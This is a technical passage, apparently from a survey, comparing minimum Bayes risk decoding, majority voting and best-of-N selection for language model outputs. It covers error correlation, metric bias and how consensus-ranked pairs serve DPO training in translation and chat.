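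In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error of an unlimited committee is Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ ), where p is each member's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error falls from 20% for a single member to about 14% for an unlimited committee. These numbers are probably pessimistic for MBR, because Li and Hai studied committees that vote yes or no. With only two possible answers, all wrong votes are the same, so S_bb is 1 under exact match, whereas wrong translations or essays can differ from each other.

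Even a modest vote share can be convincing when a model's errors are scattered across many answers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, call a model's errors diffuse at level L if no wrong answer holds more than 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. A wrong answer then cannot have a probability above 1/L, so any answer with a probability above 1/L must be correct. This threshold is one third at L = 3, but at L = 1 all the errors may fall on a single answer, so no vote share is high enough to guarantee correctness.

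The study tested three open-weight vision-language models on charts that a program had redrawn in eight styles, so the exact answers were known. When the most common answer was wrong, the median L ranged from 1.33 to 1.50 across the models, corresponding to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Because these are medians, errors were even more concentrated in many cases. Agreement still predicted correctness better than the model's average token log probability for two models, and about equally well for the third. Measuring L requires known answers, so a developer would have to estimate it on one set of problems and hope that it carries over to others.

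Khanbayov and Kurban also point out that the winner's share is too high on average, because sampling noise helps decide which answer wins. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the winner among eight samples has a share of about 64% on average, even though each answer's true share is 50%. The fraction of sample pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two draws match. This fraction equals the average of the off-diagonal entries in an exact-match utility matrix.

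Reasoning can concentrate a model's errors on the same wrong answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide, which is S_bb under exact match. It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. By the inequality above, with S_gg = 1 and S_gb = 0, correct samples then need a share of about 34% to outscore wrong ones on average, up from 27%. They may need a larger share to beat the most common wrong answer.

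Reasoning also makes errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. This could explain part of the rise in coincidence among wrong answers, because a better model gets a different set of problems wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had made at least two errors, and the rise was nearly as large. The effects of rarer errors and greater coincidence on voting roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

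The harm from relying on agreement is clearer on difficult questions. Althoubi cites Bahuguna's finding that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for one model and 65.7% for the other. Althoubi also cites Ding, who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on this benchmark when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% is uncertain because students submitted the runs without recording the model version. When Ding shuffled the order of the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, because some of the agreement had come from the position of an option rather than its content.

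### Conformity can look like accuracy

A related problem occurs when people choose among classifiers without labelled data. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, estimates how biased each classifier is by how often it disagrees with the consensus of a pool. For two classes, the rate of disagreement is

disagreement = own errors + consensus errors − 2 · shared errors

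Suppose the consensus is wrong on 20% of inputs. A perfect classifier disagrees with it on that 20%. A classifier that makes exactly the same errors as the consensus never disagrees with it, so it looks better than the perfect one when judged by disagreement. A classifier that is wrong on a different 10% of inputs disagrees with the consensus on 30%. Disagreement rises with the errors a classifier makes alone and falls with the errors it shares with the consensus.

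The damage is limited if the consensus is mostly right. Nikolaou proves that the error rate of the classifier with the least disagreement exceeds that of the best classifier by at most twice the consensus's error rate, where an error is a departure from the best possible prediction. Nikolaou does not study MBR. A classifier makes many predictions that can be compared one by one, while a candidate is a single text, but the same arithmetic applies if we treat the text as a list of yes-or-no claims. A candidate then gains agreement by repeating a popular false claim and loses agreement by correcting it.

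Nikolaou handles a pool full of near-copies by giving each cluster of similar classifiers one vote. This makes sense when someone has put five versions of the same linear model into the pool, since the number of versions is arbitrary. It makes less sense for samples from a language model, where the number of similar answers estimates how likely the model is to produce them. One vote per cluster would give a rare mistake as much influence as a common correct answer.

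### Bias and diversity in the scores

The effect of averaging on a consensus score can be calculated exactly. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, treat each pseudo-reference as a separate, imperfect estimate of how people would rate a candidate. Let hᵢ be the human rating of candidate i, uᵢⱼ its utility against pseudo-reference j, and cᵢ its consensus score. Averaged over candidates and pseudo-references,

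mean (hᵢ − cᵢ)² = mean (hᵢ − uᵢⱼ)² − mean (cᵢ − uᵢⱼ)²

The left-hand side is the squared error of the consensus scores. The first term on the right, which Kamigaito and colleagues call bias, is the average squared error of a single comparison. The second, which they call diversity, is how much a candidate's utilities vary between pseudo-references.

If a candidate has a human rating of 0.60 and two pseudo-references give it 0.50 and 0.90, its consensus score is 0.70. The squared error is 0.01, which is the bias (0.05) minus the diversity (0.04). If both pseudo-references give it 0.90, the bias is 0.09 and the diversity is zero, so the squared error is 0.09. Averaging reduces error when the scores fall on different sides of the human rating, but not when the pseudo-references make the same error.

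More varied pseudo-references aren't always better, because bias and diversity share a component, and raising diversity often raises bias too. Diversity also can't exceed bias, since the squared error would then be negative. Averaging can only remove error that the individual comparisons already contain.

Kamigaito and colleagues tested the idea on translation, summarisation and image captioning, with 64 candidates and up to 64 pseudo-references from five sampling methods. They estimated bias by replacing human ratings with the metric's score against human-written references. Unbiased sampling had the highest bias on all but one dataset, but sometimes gave the best outputs because its diversity was high. Beam search had the lowest diversity. The squared error predicted which settings gave the best results, partly because the same metric served as the utility, the stand-in for human ratings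 and the measure of output quality.

The decomposition also depends on the size of the scores, whereas MBR uses only their order. If every consensus score were 0.20 too high, the squared error could be large, but MBR would still pick the same output. The analysis explains why independent errors help, but a developer cannot use it to predict which candidate MBR will pick.

In the same experiments, going from 4 to 64 pseudo-references from unbiased sampling raised the score on the captioning set NoCaps from 42.9 to 48.6, with BERTScore as the utility. For English-to-German translation with COMET, the score rose only from 85.7 to 85.9. If much of a COMET score is q(y), there is little noise for extra pseudo-references to remove. The gain may also be smaller because translations of one sentence vary less than captions of one image. Kamigaito and colleagues also varied the metric by averaging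 eight versions trained from different random seeds. With 64 pseudo-references, this added 0.4 points on NoCaps and 0.2 in translation. The eight versions probably shared most of their errors because they had the same training data.

### Several kinds of good answer

When the samples fall into several clusters, MBR can pick an answer that belongs to none of them. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The model must reply with either troubleshooting steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Two of the six candidates are lists of steps, three are emails, and one contains a little of each. MBR with BLEURT picks the mixed reply, the only one that breaks the instruction, because it partly resembles all the others.

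To measure how often this kind of problem arises, they built 3,000 sets of responses with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Each set contained 25 responses of each type. In some sets the types were formats, such as single sentences, paragraphs, lists and tables, and in others they were emotions or purposes of a reply. They then checked how often MBR's choice from the whole set matched its choice from responses of that type alone. The choices matched in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT, compared with about 4% for a random choice. But when MBR ranked all the responses of a type using the whole set, that ranking had an average correlation of only 0.08 to 0.14 with the one it gave using that type alone. The equal mix of types makes this a severe test, because a real model may put most of its probability on one type.

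They propose three changes to the utility:

- A cut-off replaces every utility below a threshold with a small constant or zero, so that distant samples stop influencing the result.
- Clustering groups the samples with an embedding model trained to recognise their structure, and then runs MBR within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply each utility by the cosine similarity of the two texts' structural embeddings, so that samples of another type count for less.

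With BERTScore, the cut-off raised the share of outputs that were best for their type by an average of 11.7 percentage points, clustering raised it by 37.3 and structure embeddings by 38.7. With BLEURT, the gains were 5.6, 27.7 and 29.3 points. Eikema and colleagues had trained the embedding model on labelled examples of the same types, which favours the two methods that use it.

The results on ordinary instructions are less consistent. These experiments used 30 samples per prompt from the same OLMo 2 model, with BERTScore as the utility. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge, compared the chosen outputs with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and with those of GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

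| Win rate | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The 13.7-point gain on MT-Bench is large, but it amounts to only 11 of the benchmark's 80 questions, and the cut-off did slightly worse than standard MBR on the other two tests. The differences for clustering and structure embeddings on MT-Bench come to three questions or fewer. The 76.3% win rate over GPT-4o is also surprising for a model of this size, and the judge may have favoured something other than quality, such as length. Eikema and colleagues found no clear trend towards larger gains on prompts whose samples varied more in structure, which weakens the case that structure explains the improvement.

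The cut-off stops MBR from preferring a compromise between clusters, but it makes a rare good answer harder to tell from a rare bad one. Suppose every utility below 0.60 becomes zero in the five-candidate example. With two near-copies of D added, D now beats A by 0.300 to 0.292, whereas A won under the original utility because it was moderately similar to the D-like answers. With only the original five candidates, A still wins, and D's consensus score drops to zero, the same as the off-topic E's.

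For some tasks, the user wants a compromise. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) converts each sample into a structured object, such as a set of items, and computes the object with the lowest average loss, which may not match any sample. Suppose a user asks for a drug's side effects, and the three samples are "nausea and headache", "headache and rash" and "nausea and rash". If every missing or extra item counts equally as an error, the best answer lists all three effects, because each appears in two of the three samples.

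## Which rule selects better outputs when nothing is trained?

If MBR and best-of-N use different scorers, one may win only because its scorer is better. A language-model judge allows a closer comparison because it can grade an answer with or without a reference. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on chat models in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, before using either rule to produce training data.

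### One judge, with and without a reference

Five models each generated 30 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.3: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion. The judge was Prometheus-2-7B, an open model that specialises in grading. It reads the prompt, a scoring rubric, an answer and a reference, writes a short explanation, and gives a whole number from 1 to 5. MBR used the other candidates as references, one per judge call, while best-of-N used no reference.

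GPT-4o evaluated the chosen outputs on two benchmarks. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared each output with an answer from an older GPT-4 model, which gives a length-corrected win rate. On the 80 two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, it scored the outputs from 1 to 10. The first five columns of numbers below are AlpacaEval win rates in percent, and the last two are average gains over greedy decoding.

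| Rule | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | AlpacaEval gain | MT-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search | 14.8 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Longest candidate | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 40.4 | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| Prometheus best-of-N | 16.4 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 | +1.74 | +0.13 |
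| Prometheus MBR | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| BERTScore MBR | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| ROUGE MBR | 16.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| Embedding MBR | 12.1 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 42.8 | −1.42 | +0.03 |

With the same judge, MBR gained about twice as much as best-of-N and beat it on every model by 1.2 to 2.6 points on AlpacaEval. For comparison, going from Llama-2 7B to 13B adds 4.6 points under greedy decoding. MBR's outputs were somewhat longer than best-of-N's, but length alone can't explain the result, because picking the longest candidate lowered the win rate.

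The ROUGE and BERTScore rows come closer to testing pure agreement, since neither metric uses the prompt. Both came close to best-of-N on AlpacaEval, but part of their gain reflects a weak baseline, greedy decoding. On Llama-2 7B and 70B, Wu and colleagues also tried single samples, with no selection, under eight top-p and top-k settings. These beat greedy decoding by 0.9 points on average and by 1.5 at the best setting. On the same two models, ROUGE MBR gained 1.85 points, Prometheus best-of-N 2.1 and Prometheus MBR 3.35.

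The embedding result depends on the embedding model. The one in the table, SFR-Embedder, tended to select long outputs, which AlpacaEval's length correction penalises. On the two Llama-2 models, selecting with another embedder, Nomic, gained 1.6 points, while selecting with a third embedder lost half a point.

### Other judges and settings

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with five more judges. The figures are gains over greedy decoding, averaged across the same five generating models.

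| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 | 0.15 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 | 0.15 |
| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | +0.22 | 0.23 |
| JudgeLM-33B | +0.01 | +0.31 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 | 0.35 |

MBR scored higher than best-of-N for all 30 combinations of judge and generating model. The combinations all use the same 80 conversations, so they provide less evidence than 30 separate experiments would, but they do rule out a quirk of Prometheus as the explanation. The larger Llama judge selected better outputs than the smaller one under MBR but slightly worse ones under best-of-N, so a more capable judge doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

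With Llama-2 70B, both rules improved as the number of candidates rose to about 20, then levelled off. Both also improved as the temperature rose towards 1.0, and got rapidly worse beyond it. At low temperatures the candidates are too similar for the choice between them to matter much, and at high temperatures too many of them are bad. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.3, which is below the best setting for either rule.

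MBR's gains over greedy decoding were largest on writing tasks and requests for recommendations, and smaller on mathematics and coding. This pattern would be surprising if agreement alone explained the gains, because a consensus score is less reliable when a prompt has many kinds of good answer. At a temperature of 0.3, the samples may not have varied enough for this to matter. Wu and colleagues suggest that gains are smaller on reasoning tasks because few of the candidates are correct and the judges struggle to recognise them.

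### Thirty judge calls against about nine hundred

One proposed explanation for MBR's lead over best-of-N is that judges grade better when they have a reference. Another is that averaging over many comparisons smooths out the judge's individual mistakes.

The second explanation points to a confound in the number of judge calls. With 30 candidates, best-of-N makes 30 judge calls per prompt, while MBR makes 870, or 900 if each candidate is also compared with itself. The extra calls would make MBR's consensus scores less noisy even if the references had no value.

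The coarse scale makes this worse. With thirty candidates and only five possible scores, at least six candidates must share a score, and best-of-N will often have to break a tie for the top score arbitrarily. MBR gives each candidate an average of 29 whole numbers from 1 to 5, which can take 117 different values, so ties are rare unless the judge gives the same grade almost every time.

Averaging repeated gradings could make a judge's ranking of two answers much more reliable, even without a reference. Suppose a judge's scores over many gradings average 4.2 for one answer and 3.8 for another, and single gradings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.8. If we treat the scores as continuous and normally distributed, one grading of each answer ranks the better one first 64% of the time, while averaging 29 independent gradings of each does so 97% of the time.

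To separate the explanations, one experiment could grade each candidate 29 times without a reference and average the scores, and another could grade each candidate once against a single pseudo-reference. Wu and colleagues report neither, so we can't tell from their results how much of the lead comes from the references and how much from the extra calls.

Repeated grading adds no information if the judge always picks its most probable token, because the score is the same every time. The developer would have to sample the judge's output or average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. MBR gets variation without either step, because each pseudo-reference changes the judge's input.

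Other results give partial evidence on each explanation:

The two Llama judges graded from 1 to 10, which gave them twice as many possible scores as Prometheus, but MBR's lead was no smaller with them. The finer scale was therefore not enough to close the gap, although judges may use only a few of the ten scores in practice.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges, including GPT-4, matched human ratings better when they had a reference. People wrote those references, whereas a pseudo-reference comes from the model under evaluation and may contain the same mistakes as the candidate. The Llama judges are nevertheless told in their prompt that it is "the best possible answer provided by a human expert" and that answers should share its content and style. This pushes the judges towards measuring similarity, so some of MBR's lead may come from agreement rather than more accurate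 grading.

In universal self-consistency, the generating model reads all 30 candidates in one prompt and picks the most consistent one, with instructions to ignore quality. On two Llama-3.1 models, this gained 2.35 points over greedy decoding on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.85 for Prometheus MBR. Selecting by agreement can therefore help without hundreds of calls. But the two methods used different judges, so the difference between their gains doesn't measure the value of averaging pairwise scores.

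Evidence from translation suggests that averaging matters, because 1,000 machine translations together guided selection better than one human translation did, at least according to BLEURT. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 samples per sentence and selected the one that BLEURT rated highest against a human translation. Against a second human translation, that choice scored 0.774 or 0.779, depending on which of the two translations was used for selection. MBR with the samples as pseudo-references scored 0.789 and 0.790 on the same tests.

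A better scorer for best-of-N also changes the comparison. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that gives each answer one continuous score and can't accept a reference. Best-of-N with Starling gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than the 0.28 of Prometheus MBR, and won on three of the five generating models. It made only one call per candidate. Replacing Prometheus with Starling added 0.21 to best-of-N's gain, while keeping Prometheus and switching to MBR added 0.15.

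The paper gives two possible reasons for Starling's result. Starling scores much higher than Prometheus on the chat portion of RewardBench, a test of reward models, and its continuous scores can distinguish answers that Prometheus would rate equally. MBR still did best overall when it used the larger Prometheus or the 70B Llama judge. The experiments support using MBR to get more out of a judge that accepts references, but they don't show that MBR beats best-of-N when a developer can choose the best available scorer for each method.

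### Quality estimation in machine translation

In translation, best-of-N with a quality estimation (QE) metric is usually called reranking. Freitag and colleagues compared reranking with MBR on English-to-German news, using 1,000 unbiased samples from a translation model with 375 million parameters. Professional translators rated the results on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Method | Translators' rating |
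|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 4.67 |
| QE reranking with COMET-QE-20 | 4.05 |
| QE reranking with COMET-QE-21 | 3.44 |

Selecting with either QE metric gave worse translations than beam search, even though both metrics were the best of their kind in recent public evaluations. Some of the selected translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues think the candidates may be the cause. Unbiased sampling produces some very bad translations, and QE selection has no other check if the metric overrates one of them. Under MBR, such a translation also has to resemble the other samples to be selected.

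In a more detailed evaluation, translators marked every error, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. MBR with BLEURT averaged 1.66 points per sentence and beam search 2.03. The result depended on the utility, as MBR scored 1.86 with BLEU but 2.45, worse than beam search, with YiSi, which compares word embeddings. From German to English, MBR with BLEURT was ahead of beam search by 0.27 to 0.35, but the difference was not statistically significant.

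MBR also needs a reasonably good generating model. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a 93-million-parameter model, MBR was rated 3.55, compared with 4.31 for beam search. They then combined the two models and found that the quality of the candidates mattered more than that of the pseudo-references, though both made a difference. The BLEURT score was 79.0 when the larger model supplied both, 76.2 when it supplied only the candidates, and 73.0 when it supplied only the pseudo-references.

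BLEURT and COMET-QE are quite different metrics, so these results don't isolate the selection rule. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), using COMET for MBR and its reference-free relative, COMET-QE, for reranking. They also built a reranker that uses a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the model's log probability. They tuned the weights on separate data so that the selected translations would score well on COMET against human references.

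People rated the outputs from 1 to 5. The large models had learned from more than 20 million sentence pairs and the small ones from a little over 200,000.

| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
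| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |

MBR beat reranking with a single QE metric in all four tests. It scored lower than the tuned reranker on both German tests, the same on French and 0.01 higher on Russian. Expert error annotation of the large models' outputs also favoured the tuned reranker. For Russian, the experts found 186 major or critical errors in the tuned reranker's translations, 222 in MBR's, 288 in beam search's and 334 in those that COMET-QE picked.

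Reranking chose from 200 candidates and MBR from 50, because MBR takes more compute per candidate. The larger pool may have helped the tuned reranker, whose score was reliable enough to find better translations in it, but it may also have given COMET-QE alone more bad translations to overrate. Fernandes and colleagues also combined the two methods by reranking first and then running MBR on the best candidates.

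### Metric bias

Selecting outputs with a metric raises that metric's scores more than it raises quality. This effect is called metric bias, and it makes the metric unsuitable for judging the selection. It occurs even if the metric is right on average. Write a candidate's score as

m = q + e

where q is its true quality and e is the metric's error. The highest-scoring candidate usually has high quality, but it usually also has an error in its favour, because such errors help a candidate win. If q and e are independent and normally distributed, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

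variance of q / (variance of q + variance of e)

If quality q and the score's error e have equal variance, half of the gain in score from selection is error. Adding candidates increases the real gain and the error in the same proportion, so error remains half of the total. If the candidates are all about equally good, q varies little and nearly all of the gain is error. MBR's averaging reduces only the part of e that varies between pseudo-references.

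Human evaluations show how much BLEURT can overrate MBR translations. Freitag and colleagues found that MBR's English-to-German translations scored 79.0 on BLEURT, compared with 75.6 for a professional human translation and 71.6 for beam search. But translators counted 1.66 error points per sentence for MBR and only 0.39 for the human translation, the reverse of BLEURT's ranking. MBR was still a real improvement on beam search.

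Evaluating outputs with a different metric from the one that picked them is only a partial solution. In all four cases that Fernandes and colleagues tested, COMET gave higher scores to the translations COMET-QE picked than to those from beam search, but people rated them lower. The two metrics are similar models, so they overrate some of the same translations.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied the problem in translations from a more recent model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 samples per source text and collected expert ratings for six language pairs. Neural metrics overrated translations that MBR had selected with the same metric or with another neural metric. Experts did not generally rate translations from MBR or QE reranking with a single metric above those from greedy decoding.

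This result is less favourable to MBR than the one from 2021. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that candidates from a stronger model probably differ less in quality, so more of the choices depend on the metric's errors. This explanation is a guess, because the language pairs and metrics also differ between the studies.

Kovacs and colleagues got better translations by using several metrics together as the utility. An error that only one metric makes then has less influence on the choice, as in the tuned reranker. In both studies, combining scorers worked better than using a single one, for both MBR and reranking. The reliability of the score appears to matter at least as much as the selection rule.

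Metric bias could also affect the comparison on chat models, where language models both selected and evaluated the answers. Because MBR averages the judge's scores, its choices follow the judge's preferences more closely than those of best-of-N, which grades each answer once. If GPT-4o, the evaluator, shares some of those preferences, MBR's lead on the benchmarks could overstate how much better its answers are.

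Wu and colleagues compared how the judges and GPT-4o ranked candidates from Llama-3 8B. The rank correlation between MBR scores and GPT-4o's scores was only 0.05 to 0.14, depending on the judge, so they conclude that the judges are unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o. But the judges with higher correlations mostly produced larger benchmark gains, which would happen whether the preferences they shared with GPT-4o were about quality or something else.

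Four volunteers also compared outputs from Llama-2 70B on 60 prompts per method. Prometheus MBR beat greedy decoding on 18 prompts, lost on 10 and drew on 32. Best-of-N beat greedy decoding on 13, lost on 11 and drew on 36. These results favor the same methods as GPT-4o's, but if the 28 decided cases for MBR were coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur nearly one time in five. The volunteers never compared MBR with best-of-N directly.

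The models that generated these outputs are all old now, and the gains may differ in size for current ones. Wu and colleagues expect small judges to stop being useful for very strong models and very complex tasks. Averaged over the six judges, MBR's lead over best-of-N on MT-Bench was 0.30 for Llama-2 7B and 0.15 for Llama-3 70B, but 0.27 for Llama-3 8B, so the lead did not shrink steadily with model strength across the five models.

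## Which preference pairs does each kind of score make informative?

Unlike a consensus score, an intrinsic score lets a developer compare answers to different prompts. This doesn't help in DPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. If the developer adds an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every score, the margins between those answers don't change, so the developer gets the same pairs and trains the same model.

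The DPO loss does not distinguish a prompt where an excellent answer beat a good one (scores of 9 and 7, say) from a prompt where a poor answer beat a terrible one (3 and 1).

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same property. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding f(x) to the reward doesn't change the best policy. The addition multiplies every factor exp( r(x, y) / β ) in that policy by exp( f(x) / β ), and the rescaling divides this out. GRPO removes f(x) earlier, when it subtracts the group mean.

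The quality of the texts in a pair still matters, even though their scores don't appear in the loss. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out where DPO training ends if chosen outputs come from a distribution π_w and rejected outputs come independently from a distribution π_l:

π_DPO(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

If the chosen and rejected distributions, π_w and π_l, are the same, their ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing. If β = 1 and the rejected outputs are ordinary samples from π₀, then π₀ and π_l cancel, so the trained model reproduces π_w and is only as good as the chosen outputs. In experiments, better chosen outputs produced better models when the quality gap within each pair stayed constant. A pair of answers scoring 9 and 7 is therefore probably better training data than a pair scoring 3 and 1.

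### Where the absolute level helps

A developer can use absolute scores before training to drop pairs whose chosen output is poor, or to draw more samples for prompts where even the best candidate scores badly. Both steps require scores that are comparable across prompts, and not every intrinsic score is. A reward model trained only on preference pairs can shift all its scores for a prompt by an arbitrary amount, because the prompt-dependent term f(x) cancels in training. A test suite, a judge with a fixed rubric or a reward model trained on numerical ratings is a safer basis for a cut-off. A consensus score is unsuitable because it measures only agreement, which is perfect even when a prompt's samples are five copies of the same bad answer.

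A loss that trains on single outputs also seems to need the score's absolute level. Such a loss can avoid a weakness of training on pairs. DPO pushes the rejected output down relative to the chosen one even when both are better than what the model usually writes. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train on one scored output at a time. This is difficult because the formula that links reward to policy contains the term β log Z(x), which cancels only when two outputs are compared. They calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

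They get around this by replacing the reward with a quantile q, the share of π₀'s outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. For continuous rewards, the quantiles of π₀'s outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z has the exact value β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 ). The loss is

loss = ( q − β log Z − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )²

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. An output at the 90th percentile should become about 3.7 times as probable as before, and a median output about one-fifteenth as probable. Two outputs at the 95th and 85th percentiles should both become more probable, which DPO cannot express.

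On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 20.9% to 32.7% with this loss and to 30.2% with DPO. The difference is modest given uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points. Adding f(x) to the reward also leaves q unchanged. Even this loss needs only an output's rank among the model's usual outputs, which a consensus score could provide if every output were compared with the same pseudo-references.

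### Order, margin and agreement

A consensus score ranks the outputs for a prompt and gives the margin between them. The average utility between samples also measures how much they agree, which may indicate how far to trust the ranking.

The margin between two candidates a and b is an average of differences:

c(a) − c(b) = (1/N) · Σⱼ ( u(a, yⱼ) − u(b, yⱼ) )

If a and b are nearly identical, they have nearly the same utility against every pseudo-reference, so each difference is close to zero. If all the utilities on a prompt lie between 0.97 and 1, no margin can exceed 0.03. Under exact match, eight samples with the same answer give a margin of exactly zero. DPO would learn little from nearly identical outputs anyway, because an output's log probability is a sum over its tokens, and any opening words that two outputs share contribute equally to both sums and cancel in the difference.

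A small margin can also mean that the samples have little in common. The candidates all tie if every utility between different samples is 0.95, and they also tie if every utility is 0.15. The model gives nearly the same answer each time in the first case and a different answer each time in the second, and only the average utility distinguishes the two. Consensus produces large margins between these extremes, when most samples are similar and a few differ from the rest.

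The choice of score affects some pairs much more than others. In the earlier five-candidate example, both scores rank the off-topic answer E last, so E is the rejected output when the best candidate is paired with the worst. The pair is (A, E) under consensus and (D, E) under the intrinsic score. But A scores 0.19 higher than D under consensus and 0.20 lower under the intrinsic score, so the two scores produce opposite training pairs from A and D. The scores agree on five of the ten possible pairs, and E is the rejected output in four of those five. A bad rejected output makes the label less dependent on the scorer, but the pair gives less information about which good answer is better.

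### Consensus-ranked pairs in translation

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on pairs ranked by consensus alone. They started from the 7.1-billion-parameter multilingual models BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt. For each source sentence, they sampled 8 to 32 translations at a temperature of 0.7, compared each with all the others using BLEURT, and sorted them by consensus score. They did not use the accompanying human translations. After one pass of DPO over the pairs, the models translated with ordinary beam search.

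On Chinese-to-English news, training raised BLOOMZ-mt's scores from 60.3 to 63.9 on BLEURT and from 77.0 to 78.7 on COMET. The untrained model reached 63.4 and 78.3 using MBR with 32 samples, but only 61.6 and 77.6 with 8. The training pairs came from 8 samples per sentence, so the trained model did better than the method that ranked its data. One possible reason is that training pools rankings from many sentences, which averages out some of their noise. The BLEURT scores are weaker evidence because BLEURT was also the utility. But training also raised BLEU from 16.4 to 18.0, whereas MBR with 32 samples lowered it to 14.3.

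They compared four ways of making pairs from a ranked list:

- Best-worst takes the top and bottom candidates, for one pair per sentence.
- Best-middle-worst pairs the top candidate with the middle one, and the middle one with the bottom one.
- Consecutive pairs match each candidate with the next, so N candidates give N − 1 pairs.
- Pairs with a stride skip some ranks. A stride of 2 matches the first candidate with the third, the third with the fifth, and so on.

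The table gives BLEURT scores on the same Chinese-to-English test.

| Scheme | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best-middle-worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Strides of 2, 4 and 8 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Yang and colleagues label these results BLOOMZ, but the 63.9 for best-middle-worst with 8 samples matches their main result for BLOOMZ-mt, so the score before preference training was probably 60.3. If so, training on consecutive pairs from 32 samples gave almost no improvement.

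This may be because consecutive pairs have small margins. Their margins add up to the best-worst margin, so with 32 candidates the average one is only a thirty-first as large. Many of these small differences are noise. If the true margin is 0.01 and its sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.018, the two candidates are ranked correctly only 71% of the time. DPO nevertheless initially gives each of the 31 pairs as much weight as it would give a best-worst pair. The strides produce three pairs per sentence at every sample size, with larger margins, and avoid most of the loss.

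Smaller differences in the table mean little. With apparently the same settings, the stride scheme with 8 samples scores 62.3 here but 63.3 in another of their experiments, which varied β, the strength of the KL penalty.

| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
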